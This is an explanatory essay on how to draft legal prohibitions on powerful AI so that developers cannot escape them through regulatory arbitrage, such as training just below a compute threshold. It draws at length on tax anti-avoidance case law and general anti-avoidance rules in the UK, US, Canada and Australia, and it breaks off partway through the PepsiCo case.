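# Drafting AI red lines that survive regulatory arbitrage by developers

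## What is regulatory arbitrage, and what is an AI red line?

Regulatory arbitrage means arranging an activity to get lighter legal treatment without changing its economic substance. An AI red line is a legal prohibition on building, holding or using certain AI. A developer can evade a red line by changing a model, a company or a location so that the prohibition no longer applies, although the danger it was meant to prevent remains. Tax authorities have faced regulatory arbitrage for about ninety years, and much of what lawyers know about countering it comes from tax.

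Suppose a statute forbids training a model with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations because legislators believe models above that size could help people build weapons. A developer that had planned a run of 2 × 10^26 operations stops at 9.9 × 10^25 instead. It then trains the model a little further on answers from a stronger system that a foreign company sells online, and offers customers a setting that lets the model work on a hard question for an hour. The product matches the originally planned model on tests of weapons knowledge. The developer has kept its training run within the wording of the statute without lying to anyone.

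### How developers count computation

Engineers measure the computation that goes into a model in FLOP, or floating-point operations, which are single steps of arithmetic such as one multiplication. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, an article from *The George Washington Journal of Law & Technology*, compares the total to the distance a car has travelled. FLOP per second, which measures a chip's performance, would be the car's speed. A compute threshold is a legal limit based on the total. Legislators like it because more computation generally yields a more capable model, sometimes abruptly. Early versions of OpenAI's GPT-3 could hardly add or multiply, and scores on arithmetic jumped at about 2 × 10^22 FLOP, a five-thousandth of the limit in the example.

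Training adjusts a model's internal numbers, called weights, to fit a large body of data. Most of the computation goes into a long first stage, pre-training. Fine-tuning trains an existing model further, usually on a smaller and more specialised set of data, and can add capabilities with far less computation than pre-training. Distillation trains one model on the outputs of another, usually stronger, model. The second model picks up part of what the first one learned, and its developer does not have to repeat the first one's training run.

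Inference means running a trained model, and inference compute is the computing power this takes. A single request needs far less compute than a training run, but a service with hundreds of millions of users can eventually use several orders of magnitude more than its training did. A developer can also use more inference compute on a single question, for instance by letting the model reason for longer or make many attempts, which often produces a better answer.

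There is no agreed standard for measuring training compute. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* points out that most estimates cover only the final pre-training run. The EU AI Act also counts fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic training data. If the statute counts only pre-training, the developer in the example can fine-tune as much as it likes. If fine-tuning counts too, the developer has 10^24 operations left before it crosses the line. Neither count includes the hour of work on each customer's question.

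### Avoidance, evasion and compliance

Evasion breaks a law, usually through concealment or false statements. A developer who trained past the limit and reported half the true figure would be evading it. Avoidance obeys the words of a law but defeats its purpose. The ride-hailing company Uber has been accused of both, and *Tech, Regulatory Arbitrage, and Limits* (Pollman, 2019) describes the episodes. Uber classed its drivers as independent contractors, which spared it the costs of employment law, and it openly defended that reading of the law. It also secretly built a tool called Greyball, which identified officials posing as customers to gather evidence, showed them a fake version of the app and blocked them from booking rides. Much conduct is harder to classify, and scholars call the area between evasion and avoidance "avoision".

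A developer that responds to a statute by training and selling a smaller, weaker model has changed its behaviour as legislators hoped and has not exploited a loophole. Pollman cites research on penalties that similarly led manufacturers to develop energy-efficient cars and light bulbs.

But this developer's records may look exactly like those of the developer in the opening example, since both stopped at 9.9 × 10^25 operations because of the law. *Red Teaming AI Policy* (Yew, Marino and Venkatasubramanian, 2025), a study of how companies might respond to the EU AI Act, sets three conditions for the behaviour it looks for: it complies with the letter of the law, it runs contrary to the law's intent, and it is economically rational. The maker of the weaker model meets the first condition and probably the third, so only the second distinguishes the two developers. A workable test therefore has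 to establish whether the danger legislators had in mind is still present in the finished product, which requires someone to examine what the product can do.

Both developers want to stay below the line, so motive alone is a poor guide. Writing about regulatory arbitrage in general, Partnoy (2019) argues in *The Law of Two Prices* that scholars should stop calling the practice "perfectly legal" and should consider, among other things, whether the people involved reasonably believe that their transaction ought to receive the favourable treatment. The maker of a weaker model can reasonably believe that the law should leave the model alone, but the developer who rebuilt the forbidden capability by other means would find that belief harder to maintain.

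Whether a company has engaged in regulatory arbitrage therefore depends on how one describes the law's purpose, and people can disagree about that in good faith. When the EU began to regulate genetically modified organisms, seed producers turned to nuclear radiation and mutagenic chemicals to create crops with similar qualities that did not count as "genetically modified". Yew and colleagues use this as an example of escaping a law's scope, though they say only that it was "perhaps" contrary to the regulation's intent. The producers defeated that intent if the aim was to control the risks of altered crops in general, but not if legislators were worried only about one laboratory technique. Pollman mentions the same crops as a case in which avoidance may have brought an unexpected benefit. A court faces the same problem of interpretation when an AI statute sets a numerical threshold without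 naming the danger it is meant to address.

A dangerous model can also fall below a threshold without its developer trying to avoid the law. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* cites estimates that better algorithms have the same effect as doubling training compute every nine months. At that rate, a developer could match the performance of a model trained with 10^26 operations eighteen months later using about 2.5 × 10^25. The remedy in that case is to update the threshold.

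### Fleischer's account of arbitrage

The law professor Victor Fleischer set out a general theory in his article "Regulatory Arbitrage" (2010). According to the abstract, reproduced in TaxProf Blog's *Fleischer* (2010), arbitrage exploits the gap between the economics of a deal and its regulatory treatment. The parties restructure the deal to reduce its regulatory costs "without unduly altering the underlying economics". He adds that the practice shifts the burden of regulation onto other people and undermines the rule of law, because it is mostly available to the rich and well advised.

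Pollman reports Fleischer's example of a company choosing where to incorporate. Delaware would minimise its agency costs, which are the losses that arise when managers pursue their own interests at the owners' expense. Bermuda would lower its tax bill without changing its business, but the company would have somewhat worse governance. Fleischer considers choosing Bermuda rational as long as the regulatory savings exceed the added transaction costs. An AI developer faces the same trade-off between whatever the prohibition would have cost it and the expense of stopping a run early, buying outputs from a stronger model and paying for an hour of computation per question.

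Arbitrage thus has a price, and Fleischer names five constraints that raise it:

- Legal constraints are rules written against planning itself, such as anti-avoidance sections, catch-all clauses, "look-through" provisions and statutory tests of economic substance.
- Transaction costs include the costs of searching, bargaining and monitoring, and the losses that follow when one side of a deal knows more than the other.
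- Professional constraints come from the reputation that lawyers and their firms want to keep.
- Ethical constraints come from advisers' sense of what they may decently recommend, even where it is lawful.
- Political constraints come from the goodwill that a company must spend to obtain government approval or favourable treatment.

Fleischer thought that professional and ethical constraints might be "almost trivial" in practice, given how common arbitrage is. That leaves legal rules and cost as the main constraints, which are also the two that someone drafting a statute can influence most.

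Pollman adds the public's tolerance, or "social license". In 2017, after a run of scandals, London's transport authority refused to renew Uber's licence, citing Greyball among its reasons. Uber won a licence back on appeal in 2018, for a shorter term than usual, after agreeing to new leadership in London and independent oversight of its British business. But Pollman acknowledges that such pressure works only if people can see the conduct. Anyone in London could see Uber's cars, whereas outsiders may learn little about a training run inside a data centre unless the law requires disclosure.

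She also observes that laws come in bundles, so a company that moves abroad to escape one rule takes on the rest of the new country's laws, and may lose access to investors and skilled staff. This discourages relocation, but less so when a company can escape one law and keep everything else. Before the EU's General Data Protection Regulation took effect, for example, Facebook shifted responsibility for the data of 1.5 billion users from its Irish office to its American headquarters by changing its terms and conditions, without moving its business.

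Partnoy argues that trading does not eliminate opportunities for regulatory arbitrage, whereas price gaps in financial markets usually close as traders buy at the lower price and sell at the higher one. He imagines a bank holding a share worth $100, on which capital rules impose a cost of 1%, so that the position costs $101. A derivative with the same economic effect carries a charge of 0.5% and costs $100.50. However much people trade, the 50-cent difference remains until somebody changes the rule. If the same holds for AI, developers will be rewarded for getting round a red line for as long as it is in force, and legislators cannot expect the problem to fade as the industry gets used to the law.

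*The Offshore Origins of Regulatory Arbitrage* (Murray, 2026) traces the term to debates about offshore finance in the era of deregulation. Murray objects to applying it to every kind of legal avoidance, which he thinks encourages fatalism about regulation. Fleischer's list partly supports him, since a rule that makes arbitrage expensive can discourage much of it without making it impossible.

### Bans and thresholds

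Most of the compute limits now in law only trigger duties, although people often call any legal limit on AI a red line. A developer may cross one of these thresholds provided that it then tests the model, publishes documents or reports incidents. The table lists the main examples alongside two prohibitions.

| Law | Type of line | What it covers | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 5 | Ban | Nine practices, among them social scoring and "nudification" apps | Eight apply since February 2025, the ninth since 2 December 2026 |
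| EU AI Act, Article 51 | Duties | General-purpose models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP, which the Act presumes to have high-impact capabilities; a developer may contest this | Applies since August 2025 |
| California, SB 53 | Duties | Models trained with more than 10^26 operations, fine-tuning included; the heaviest duties fall on developers with revenue above $500 million a year, counting affiliates | Applies since January 2026 |
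| New York, RAISE Act | Duties | Large developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations | Signed in December 2025, applies from January 2027 |
| US Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Ban | AI that matches or exceeds human abilities across a broad range of tasks, or that could disempower humanity | A bill, not enacted |

The EU is still adding to its list of banned AI practices, and the European Commission's *AI Act* page now gives nine. The newest ban covers AI systems that produce realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material. It was added by an amending regulation that, according to the law firm Cooley, entered into force on 27 July 2026. The maximum fine is €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) notes that the ban is not confined to systems designed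 for those purposes, so a company could not escape it just by relabelling a nudification app as a general image editor.

Bans also differ in the acts they forbid. The newest EU prohibition, as quoted in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (Jarovsky, 2026), lists placing a system on the market, putting it into service and using it, but not training it. The American bill would also cover development. According to Sanders and Casar's summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, no person or entity may "develop or deploy" superintelligent AI. They propose penalties for attempting to violate or circumvent the prohibition. A company would face dissolution, which they call the "corporate death penalty", and an individual up to 20 years in prison.

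Whether a red line is a ban or a trigger affects how hard developers will try to get around it. A company that stays below a trigger saves the cost of compliance. For the EU AI Act, Yew and colleagues cite estimates of up to €400,000 for some systems, or as much as 17% on top of development costs. They point out that these costs give firms a reason to escape the Act's requirements, while its heavy fines give them a reason to follow its wording, so avoidance becomes more attractive than either compliance or open breach. Under a ban, a company stands to lose the whole product, so it can afford to spend much more on avoiding the rule.

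This is one reason to be cautious about using the existing compute thresholds for a prohibition. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* defends them as a filter for selecting models for closer scrutiny, and says they should not be an end in themselves. If a dangerous model falls below the threshold, regulators lose their early warning about it, and if the threshold is also the only boundary of a ban, the model is legal.

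## How did courts learn to look past the form of a tax scheme?

Whether a model trained just below a compute threshold is legal depends on how literally a court reads the statute. Judges have faced the same choice over tax schemes since the 1930s. They can accept the form a taxpayer gave a transaction or apply the law to its substance, a method known as "substance over form". American judges adopted a version of this method early, while British judges rejected it at first and moved towards it in 1981.

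### The Duke of Westminster's gardener

In August 1930, the Duke of Westminster signed a deed promising 38 shillings a week to Frank Allman, who had worked for him for more than 27 years. The payments would run for seven years if both men lived that long, and the Duke owed them whether or not Allman kept working. The Duke's solicitors wrote to Allman that he could still claim full wages on top, but that they expected him to be content with the deed money plus whatever brought his weekly total up to his old wage. If that wage was 60 shillings, as one of the judges assumed, Allman now received 38 shillings under the deed and 22 shillings as pay.

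The arrangement changed only the Duke's tax. He could not deduct wages from his income when calculating surtax, an additional tax on high incomes, but he could deduct annual payments that a deed obliged him to make. He reportedly had such arrangements with about 100 employees. The tax authorities argued that the payments were in substance wages.

The House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, ruled for the Duke by four to one in *Inland Revenue Comrs v Duke of Westminster* (1935, reported in 1936). Lord Tomlin wrote that "every man is entitled if he can to order his affairs" so as to pay less tax, and he wanted to put an end to the supposed doctrine of substance. The majority took the substance of a deal to be the legal rights it created.

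Those rights were real because, as Lord Macmillan pointed out, an employee could leave the Duke's service and still collect the weekly payment, a risk he thought few employers would care to take. Lord Atkin dissented, but he too looked to the legal effect of the documents. He read the solicitors' letter, which Allman had signed, as a contract to accept the deed money as part of his 60 shillings, and so concluded that the payments were wages.

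### Mrs Gregory's six-day company

Four months earlier, the U.S. Supreme Court had ruled against a taxpayer in *Gregory v. Helvering*, although she had met every word of the statute. Mrs Gregory owned all of United Mortgage Corporation, which held 1,000 shares in another company, Monitor Securities. She wanted to sell the Monitor shares and keep the proceeds. If United Mortgage had simply handed her the shares, she would have owed tax on a dividend. She took a longer route:

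1. On 18 September 1928 she set up a new company in Delaware, the Averill Corporation.
2. Three days later United Mortgage transferred the Monitor shares to Averill, and Averill issued all of its own shares to her.
3. On 24 September she dissolved Averill, which passed the Monitor shares to her as its only assets.
4. She immediately sold them for $133,333.33.

She subtracted $57,325.45 in costs from the price and reported a capital gain of $76,007.88. The tax commissioner treated the full $133,333.33 as a dividend.

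Her case rested on how the Revenue Act of 1928 defined a reorganization. The Act did not tax shareholders when they received shares under a "plan of reorganization", and it defined a reorganization to include any transfer of assets from one corporation to another after which the first corporation, or its shareholders, controlled the second. United Mortgage had transferred assets to Averill, and United Mortgage's sole shareholder controlled Averill. The Board of Tax Appeals, which heard the case first, accepted her argument. It reasoned that judges had little room to infer anything more from such a detailed statute.

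In *Helvering v. Gregory* (1934), Judge Learned Hand of the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit reversed the Board. He agreed that detail narrows the room for interpretation, but held that a sentence can mean more than its separate words, "as a melody is more than the notes". Congress had created the exemption so that people in business could combine, divide or rearrange their holdings without an immediate tax bill. Hand cited committee reports that gave the aim as ensuring "ordinary business transactions will not be prevented", but Averill had conducted no business and was never going to.

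The U.S. Supreme Court upheld the lower court's decision. Justice Sutherland accepted that taxpayers may reduce their taxes by any means the law permits, and that a wish to save tax would not have invalidated a real reorganization. He therefore set motive aside and asked whether Mrs Gregory had done "the thing which the statute intended". He concluded that she had not, because the reorganization was only a device for transferring shares to her.

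Hand had also accepted that the steps took place, whereas the commissioner treated them as though they had never happened. Averill was a real company, and the shares did pass through it. The steps failed only because they were not what Congress meant by a reorganization. A court can therefore rule against an avoidance scheme without finding that anyone lied, so accurate training records may not protect a developer.

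### Ramsay's two loans

W. T. Ramsay Ltd, a British farming company, made a taxable gain of £187,977 in its accounting period ending in May 1973. To cancel the tax, it bought a ready-made scheme from specialists, whose own letter called it "a pure tax avoidance scheme". The plan was to create two assets, shift value from one to the other, and then claim a loss that counted for tax and a matching gain that did not. The judgment in *Ramsay (W T) Ltd v Commissioners of Inland Revenue* (1981) sets out how it worked:

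1. Ramsay paid £185,034 for shares in a company called Caithmead. On 23 February 1973 it also made Caithmead two loans, L1 and L2, of £218,750 each. Both carried 11% interest, and Ramsay could, once only, lower the rate on one and raise the rate on the other to match.
2. On 2 March it cut the interest on L1 to zero and raised that on L2 to 22%. It sold L2 the same day for £391,481, a gain of £172,731. Ramsay claimed that this gain was exempt because the law did not tax an original lender who sold a simple debt.
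3. On 9 March Caithmead went into liquidation and had to repay L1. Its shares were by then worth little, and Ramsay sold them for £9,387, a loss of £175,647.

The gain and the loss differed by only £2,916. A finance house had lent the money for the loans on terms that ensured repayment. Apart from fees and expenses, Ramsay's financial position was unchanged, but it now had a loss to set against its original gain.

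Every step in Ramsay's scheme was genuine, so on a strict reading of the Duke of Westminster's case each had its own tax effect. Lord Wilberforce, giving the leading opinion in the House of Lords, kept the rule that a court must accept genuine documents, but said it did not require judges to view a transaction "in blinkers, isolated from any context to which it properly belongs". If the parties had planned a series of steps as a whole, the court could apply the statute to the whole series. Parliament had taxed real gains and allowed for real losses, and Ramsay's scheme, taken as a whole, had produced neither.

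### Planned steps as one transaction

Under the step-transaction doctrine in American law, a court treats steps that people planned together as a single transaction. It compares where the parties began with where they ended.

The method used in Ramsay also works on schemes that, unlike Ramsay's, do not end where they began. In *Furniss v Dawson* (1984), the owners of two family companies had agreed a price with a buyer. According to ACCA, the accountancy body, they then exchanged their shares for shares in an Isle of Man company, which sold the family companies to the buyer. The House of Lords ruled that the owners should be taxed as if they had sold directly.

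Courts also had to decide how certain the later steps of a scheme must be. No contract bound Ramsay to finish its scheme, but Lord Wilberforce thought it enough that everyone expected it to do so and that there was no practical likelihood of anything else. Other planners responded by deliberately adding some uncertainty. The UK Supreme Court's *UBS AG v Commissioners for Her Majesty's Revenue and Customs* (2016) describes the case of Scottish Provident, an insurer that wanted to create a deductible loss. It gave Citibank an option to buy government bonds from it at a price of 70, well below their expected value. Citibank gave it an option to buy the same quantity back at 90, so that neither side could really lose. The parties chose 90 because it left a small chance that the insurer would not use its option, which allowed the insurer to argue that the two options were separate transactions.

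The Lords rejected the argument in 2004. They called the added risk a "commercially irrelevant contingency" and judged the scheme as the parties had meant it to work. By the same reasoning, an AI developer that planned one training run in two stages could not make them count as separate runs by giving its board a formal chance to cancel the second.

### When form wins

For a time *Ramsay* seemed to give British judges a special power over tax avoidance. Under the strong version in the House of Lords' decision in *Commissioners of Inland Revenue v McGuckian* (1997), the court removes any artificial step inserted only for a tax advantage and applies the statute to what remains.

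The Lords retreated from this in *Barclays Mercantile Business Finance Ltd v Mawson (Inspector of Taxes)* (2004). On 31 December 1993 Barclays Mercantile, a leasing company, bought a gas pipeline under the Irish Sea from Bord Gáis Éireann, Ireland's state gas company, for about £91 million. It immediately leased the pipeline back for an initial period of more than 30 years. As owner, it claimed capital allowances, which let a business deduct the falling value of its equipment from taxable profits. Under the lease, the rent would change if the allowances proved unavailable, so Bord Gáis also had a stake in the outcome. The Irish Times put Bord Gáis's potential liability at about €51 million.

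Barclays Mercantile won because it met the statute's conditions for the allowance. A trader qualified if it had spent capital on machinery or plant for the purposes of its trade and owned the equipment as a result. Barclays Mercantile had paid for the pipeline and owned it, and leasing equipment was its ordinary trade. The seller's reasons for the deal and its use of the money were not part of the test. The UK Supreme Court later explained that where legislation directs a court to one specific transaction, related transactions are unlikely to matter.

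The Lords used the case to restate Ramsay as ordinary purposive interpretation. A court first asks what kind of transaction the provision was meant to cover, and then whether the actual transaction fits. *Interpreting Tax Statutes*, an article on these cases, notes that they cast doubt on whether Britain ever had a separate judicial principle against tax avoidance. On the same day, the Lords found for Barclays Mercantile and against Scottish Provident because the two provisions set different tests. In *Royal Bank of Canada v HMRC* (2025), Supreme Court judges still disagreed over when and how Ramsay applies, according to a commentary on Mondaq.

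A statute that only forbids training runs above 10^26 operations looks more like the capital allowance provision than the reorganization clause, because applying it requires settling only one fact about one activity. A court could reasonably decide that legislators chose a number for the sake of certainty, and that a run of 9.9 × 10^25 operations is lawful whatever the developer does next.

### What a court needs

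A court can reach a different result only if it can tell what the provision is for. Hand had committee reports and the ordinary meaning of "reorganization". The judges in the UBS case had less evidence of purpose. In January 2004 the bank put £91.88 million of bonuses for 426 employees into shares in a Jersey company it had created a few days earlier. The shares carried a short-lived restriction that was unlikely to take effect but appeared to qualify them for a tax exemption for restricted shares. The legislation did not state its purpose or exclude restrictions that served only to avoid tax, and neighbouring chapters dealt expressly with other kinds of avoidance.

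Lord Reed called the banks' arguments on these points "forceful", and the Court of Appeal had accepted them. He found the purpose in the history of the legislation. Parliament had postponed the tax because shares that an employee may have to forfeit are hard to value until the risk has passed. A restriction that existed only to obtain the exemption had nothing to do with that problem, so the UK Supreme Court ruled, twelve years after the bank set up the scheme, that the exemption did not apply. Legislators who write the purpose of an AI red line into its text could spare a court much of the work of finding it.

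The court also needs evidence of the whole plan. In Mrs Gregory's case, the dates showed that Averill existed for six days. Ramsay's advisers described their scheme in a letter, and UBS sent employees a brochure explaining each stage. An AI developer's training log may look the same whether the developer complied with a rule or avoided it, so the equivalent evidence would be training plans, computing budgets and contracts for another model's outputs.

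Finally, the court needs a benchmark transaction to compare with the scheme. For Mrs Gregory it was a dividend, and for the Dawsons it was a direct sale. Choosing a benchmark can be difficult even after a scheme has failed. In the UBS litigation, the first tribunal taxed the employees as if they had received cash, while a narrower argument by the tax authorities would have taxed them on the value of their shares. With AI, the natural benchmark is the larger training run that the developer would otherwise have done. Internal plans may record such a run, but a developer that designed its work around the threshold from the start may never have planned one.

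### Do judges rewrite the statute?

Lord Tomlin feared that a doctrine of substance would replace law with "the incertain and crooked cord of discretion". Ramsay's lawyers made a similar argument in 1981. They said that if a taxpayer escaped tax through a gap in the law, Parliament should close it, as Australia and New Zealand had tried to do with general anti-avoidance statutes. Judges who closed it themselves, they argued, would be changing the law after people had relied on it.

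Lord Wilberforce replied that he was applying the existing statute to new devices, as courts ordinarily do. He said that waiting for Parliament to deal with each device would lose tax revenue, overload Parliament, or both. Barclays Mercantile's victory supports him, since judges who simply wanted to punish avoidance would have had little reason to let the bank keep its allowances. His reply is most convincing when judges find the statute's purpose in evidence older than the scheme, such as the committee reports Hand used, and weaker when they infer it from little more than the general aims of a tax.

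The objection is stronger for an AI ban than it was in these cases. Mrs Gregory and Ramsay only had to pay the tax they would have owed without their schemes. The American superintelligence bill would punish violations by dissolving companies and imprisoning individuals, and courts traditionally read criminal statutes narrowly, in the defendant's favour. Judges may well refuse to treat two training runs as one based on an unstated purpose if the result is a prison sentence.

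## How does a general anti-avoidance rule work?

A general anti-avoidance rule, or GAAR, lets an authority or court cancel the benefit of an arrangement that abuses other provisions. Ramsay's lawyers argued in 1981 that Parliament, rather than the courts, should deal with tax avoidance, and several legislatures have done so with a GAAR. Canada adopted one in 1988 and the UK in 2013. In 2010 the U.S. Congress codified the American courts' test of whether a transaction has economic substance. Many tax treaties now contain a similar rule, the principal purpose test.

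In *Introducing a General Anti-Avoidance Rule (GAAR)* (2016), an International Monetary Fund drafting note, Waerzeggers and Hillier describe the aim of a GAAR as striking down "blatant, artificial or contrived" arrangements without impeding ordinary commerce. They admit that the line between the two is a matter of degree.

### Australia's failed section 260

Australia had a general rule decades before Canada or the UK. Section 260 of its Income Tax Assessment Act 1936 voided, as against the tax commissioner, any arrangement with the purpose or effect of avoiding income tax. Read literally, this covered a father who gave shares to his daughter and so stopped earning dividends on them. Judges narrowed the section by exempting arrangements that made sense as ordinary business or family dealings, and by letting taxpayers use any choice the Act itself offered. In Cridland's case (1977), a university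 student bought a small stake in farming trusts to qualify as a primary producer, because farmers could average their income over several years for tax purposes. The High Court of Australia let him keep the benefit.

Section 260 also gave the commissioner no power to replace a void arrangement with another. If an Australian court had applied it to Mrs Gregory's six-day company, every step would have been void. She would still have owned United Mortgage, which would still have owned the Monitor shares, and there would have been no dividend to tax.

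In 1981 the Australian Parliament replaced the section with Part IVA of the same Act. Part IVA lists what counts as evidence of purpose and lets the commissioner add the missing income to the taxpayer's assessment.

### The elements of a modern rule

Modern rules share most of five elements: an arrangement, a benefit, a purpose test, an abuse test and a power to rewrite the result.

Legislators define "arrangement" broadly. The UK's *Finance Act 2013* covers any agreement, understanding or series of transactions, "whether or not legally enforceable", so making a contract non-binding or agreeing the last step only informally does not take a scheme outside the rule.

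The benefit is the tax saved, measured against what the taxpayer would otherwise have done. Under Part IVA, this alternative must be reasonable, judged mainly by the substance of the scheme and its non-tax results. The decision-maker must ignore the tax that the alternative would have produced, so a taxpayer cannot argue that it would have done nothing at all rather than pay.

Purpose tests differ in how large a part tax must have played. Part IVA generally requires that avoiding tax was the sole or dominant purpose. Before 2024, Canada's *Income Tax Act* (1985) excused a transaction undertaken "primarily for bona fide purposes". Since then, a transaction has met the purpose test if the tax benefit was one of its main purposes. Judges in all these countries infer purpose from circumstances such as timing, steps and money flows, so a director's testimony about honest intentions does not settle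 the matter.

An abuse test protects tax planning that legislators wanted. Someone who puts money into a pension mainly to save tax has a tax purpose but is doing what the law encourages. Australia has no separate abuse test, and relies on a purpose test and an exception for choices the tax law expressly offers.

Finally, the authority needs to rewrite the tax result. Under section 245 of the Canadian Act, it may disallow a deduction, allocate income to another person, recharacterise a payment or ignore a tax effect. The UK requires adjustments to be "just and reasonable", and gives other people 12 months to claim matching relief so that HMRC, the tax authority, does not collect the same tax twice.

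| Rule | Purpose test | Further test | Burden of proof | Added cost of losing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canada, section 245 | Tax benefit was one of the main purposes | Misuse or abuse of the provisions used | Government, on abuse | 25% of the extra tax, unless disclosed |
| UK, Finance Act 2013 | Tax advantage was one of the main purposes | No reasonable view that the course of action was reasonable | HMRC | 60% of the tax advantage |
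| Australia, Part IVA | Sole or dominant purpose; for diverted profits, a principal purpose | None | Taxpayer | For diverted profits, tax at 40% |
| US, section 7701(o) | Taxpayer lacked a substantial non-tax purpose, or its economic position did not meaningfully change | The doctrine must be "relevant" | Usually the taxpayer | 20% of the underpaid tax, or 40% if not disclosed |
| Treaties, principal purpose test | Treaty benefit was one of the principal purposes | Exception if the benefit fits the treaty's object and purpose | Taxpayer, on the exception | None in the treaty |

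### Abuse in the Canadian courts

David Dodge, a senior finance official when Canada drafted its rule, expected a transaction's purpose to decide most cases. The Canadian Chamber of Commerce's *GAAR Submission* (2023) quotes his 1988 explanation that section 245 "relies basically on the non-tax purpose test", with the object and spirit of the legislation as a guide for borderline cases. In practice, most of the difficult cases have depended on whether the transaction was abusive.

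The Supreme Court of Canada first applied the rule in *Canada Trustco* (2005). A mortgage company had bought truck trailers for $120 million, mostly with borrowed money, and leased them back to the seller through an intermediary. The company bore little risk but claimed depreciation on the full price. The court asked whether there was a tax benefit, whether the transaction had a genuine non-tax purpose, and whether it was abusive. It put the burden of proving abuse on the government and gave taxpayers the benefit of any doubt. The company won because depreciation was based on what an owner had paid, and it had paid $120 million. Barclays Mercantile had won in Britain a year earlier for much the same reason.

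*Deans Knight* concerned a numerical limit. A struggling drug company had large unused losses. Section 111(5) of the Canadian Act stopped a company from using such losses in a new business after someone acquired control of the company, meaning a majority of its votes. An investor therefore took less than half the votes but gained much of a majority shareholder's influence by contract. The company sold its old business, raised money from the public and set nearly $65 million of losses and other deductions against its new investment income.

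In *Deans Knight Income Corp. v. Canada* (2023), the Supreme Court of Canada disallowed the deductions by seven votes to one. The majority held that section 111(5) existed to stop unrelated people from acquiring a company to use its losses in another business, and that these transactions had achieved that result without crossing the voting threshold. Justice Côté, dissenting, argued that Parliament had deliberately chosen a clear test of control. The transactions closely resemble a developer's decision to stop just below a compute threshold, and the government won because the court could identify the threshold's purpose.

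Parliament amended section 245 the following year. It lowered the threshold for the purpose test, added a penalty and made a significant lack of economic substance "an important consideration" pointing to abuse. The Government of Canada lists signs that economic substance is lacking, including money that flows in a circle and a tax benefit worth more than the expected non-tax return. A lease like Canada Trustco's would now be harder to defend, though the government would still have to prove abuse.

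Courts are still deciding cases under the earlier wording, and taxpayers win some of them. In November 2025 the Federal Court of Appeal found no abuse in a complex series of transactions within the Quebecor media group. Mondaq summarises the ruling as a warning that the GAAR does not allow courts to infer limits Parliament did not enact.

Three months later, the same court ruled against DAC Investment Holdings. As Alvarez & Marsal's *FCA Overturns TCC in DAC Investments GAAR Decision* (2026) explains, the company moved its legal home to the British Virgin Islands before selling shares at a gain. The move ended its status as a "Canadian-controlled private corporation", so it escaped rules meant to stop owners from deferring tax through such companies. A lower court had found that the move was not abusive. According to Aird & Berlis' *Federal Court of Appeal Applies GAAR to CCPC Planning* (2026),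 disputes of this kind are likely to continue despite the 2024 amendments.

### The UK's double reasonableness test

The UK rule applies to arrangements that "cannot reasonably be regarded as a reasonable course of action". A tribunal decides whether anybody could reasonably consider the arrangement reasonable, not whether the tribunal itself does. If informed people could honestly disagree about that, the rule should not apply.

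Under the Act, the relevant circumstances include the policy behind the tax provisions, any "contrived or abnormal steps" and any intention to exploit a shortcoming in the law. A tax loss much larger than the economic loss is one sign of abuse, unless legislators anticipated that result. Ramsay's loss would fit this description.

The drafters wanted a narrow rule, but Hatjantonas (2012), in *Draft GAAR double reasonableness test*, warned that existing case law on reasonableness might make it more intrusive than intended. Campaigners hoped the rule would have a broad effect, and Tax Research UK's *Why the Duke of Westminster tax case is dead and buried* (2013) quoted official guidance that taxation is not "a game where taxpayers can indulge in any ingenious scheme". The guidance rejects the idea that the Duke's case permits every avoidance device, but the double reasonableness test still lets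 taxpayers choose the cheaper of two ordinary courses of action.

HMRC must complete a set procedure before its adjustments under the rule take effect. It first notifies the taxpayer, who has 45 days to respond. If the case is contested, HMRC then refers the arrangement to an advisory panel whose members are independent of HMRC. The panel's opinion is not binding, but a court must take it into account. The panel sided with HMRC in its first opinion, on employee benefit trusts, according to International Tax Review's *Boost for HMRC after first GAAR ruling*.

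### One scheme under two rules

Suppose American investors own a Canadian company whose value comes from oil and gas rights in Alberta. If they sell their shares directly, Canada will tax the gain. So they first transfer the shares to a company they set up in Luxembourg, whose treaty with Canada exempts such gains, and the Luxembourg company then sells them. This is a simplified version of the Alta Energy case.

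Under section 245, the exemption is a tax benefit, and tax was the reason for the transfer, so the remaining question is whether the transfer was abusive. Torys' *Treaty shopping* (2020) reports that the Federal Court of Appeal unanimously found that it was not. The Supreme Court of Canada agreed in 2021, so the investors keep the money. Canada had offered the exemption to residents of Luxembourg without requiring closer ties to the country, and the company was a resident.

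Applied to the same facts, the principal purpose test denies the exemption if it is reasonable to conclude that obtaining it was one of the principal purposes of the transfer. The company can then recover the exemption only by showing that granting it accords with the treaty's object and purpose. The company would probably fail to show this, because countries that adopted the test through a 2017 multilateral convention also added a preamble stating that their treaties should not create opportunities for treaty shopping.

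They would lose because the treaty's stated purpose had changed and because they now had to prove their case. But claiming a treaty exemption does not by itself trigger a rule of this type. In *Burlington*, a British case about another purpose-based treaty rule, Lady Justice Falk observed that countries cannot have meant an anti-abuse rule to apply whenever somebody uses an exemption the treaty specifically grants. Solicitors Journal's *HMRC v Burlington Loan Management* reports her view that "something more" is required.

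### PepsiCo and the missing alternative

A GAAR can also fail before a court considers whether there was abuse. In 2009 two American companies in the PepsiCo group agreed that Schweppes Australia would bottle and sell Pepsi, Mountain Dew and Gatorade. Schweppes would buy the drink concentrate and could use the brands, but the contracts mentioned no royalty for using them. Schweppes paid an Australian company in the PepsiCo group, which kept a small margin and passed nearly all the money to an affiliate in Singapore. The American companies therefore received no royalty on which Australia could charge withholding tax.

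The tax commissioner thought part of the concentrate price was really a payment for the brands. He claimed withholding tax or, failing that, diverted profits tax, which Australia had added to Part IVA in 2017 to deal with multinationals. For the diverted profits claim, he had to compare the deal with a reasonable alternative, and he proposed two. The contracts could have said that the payments covered everything PepsiCo provided, or that the payments included a royalty. He saw these as small changes of wording that left the commercial bargain intact.

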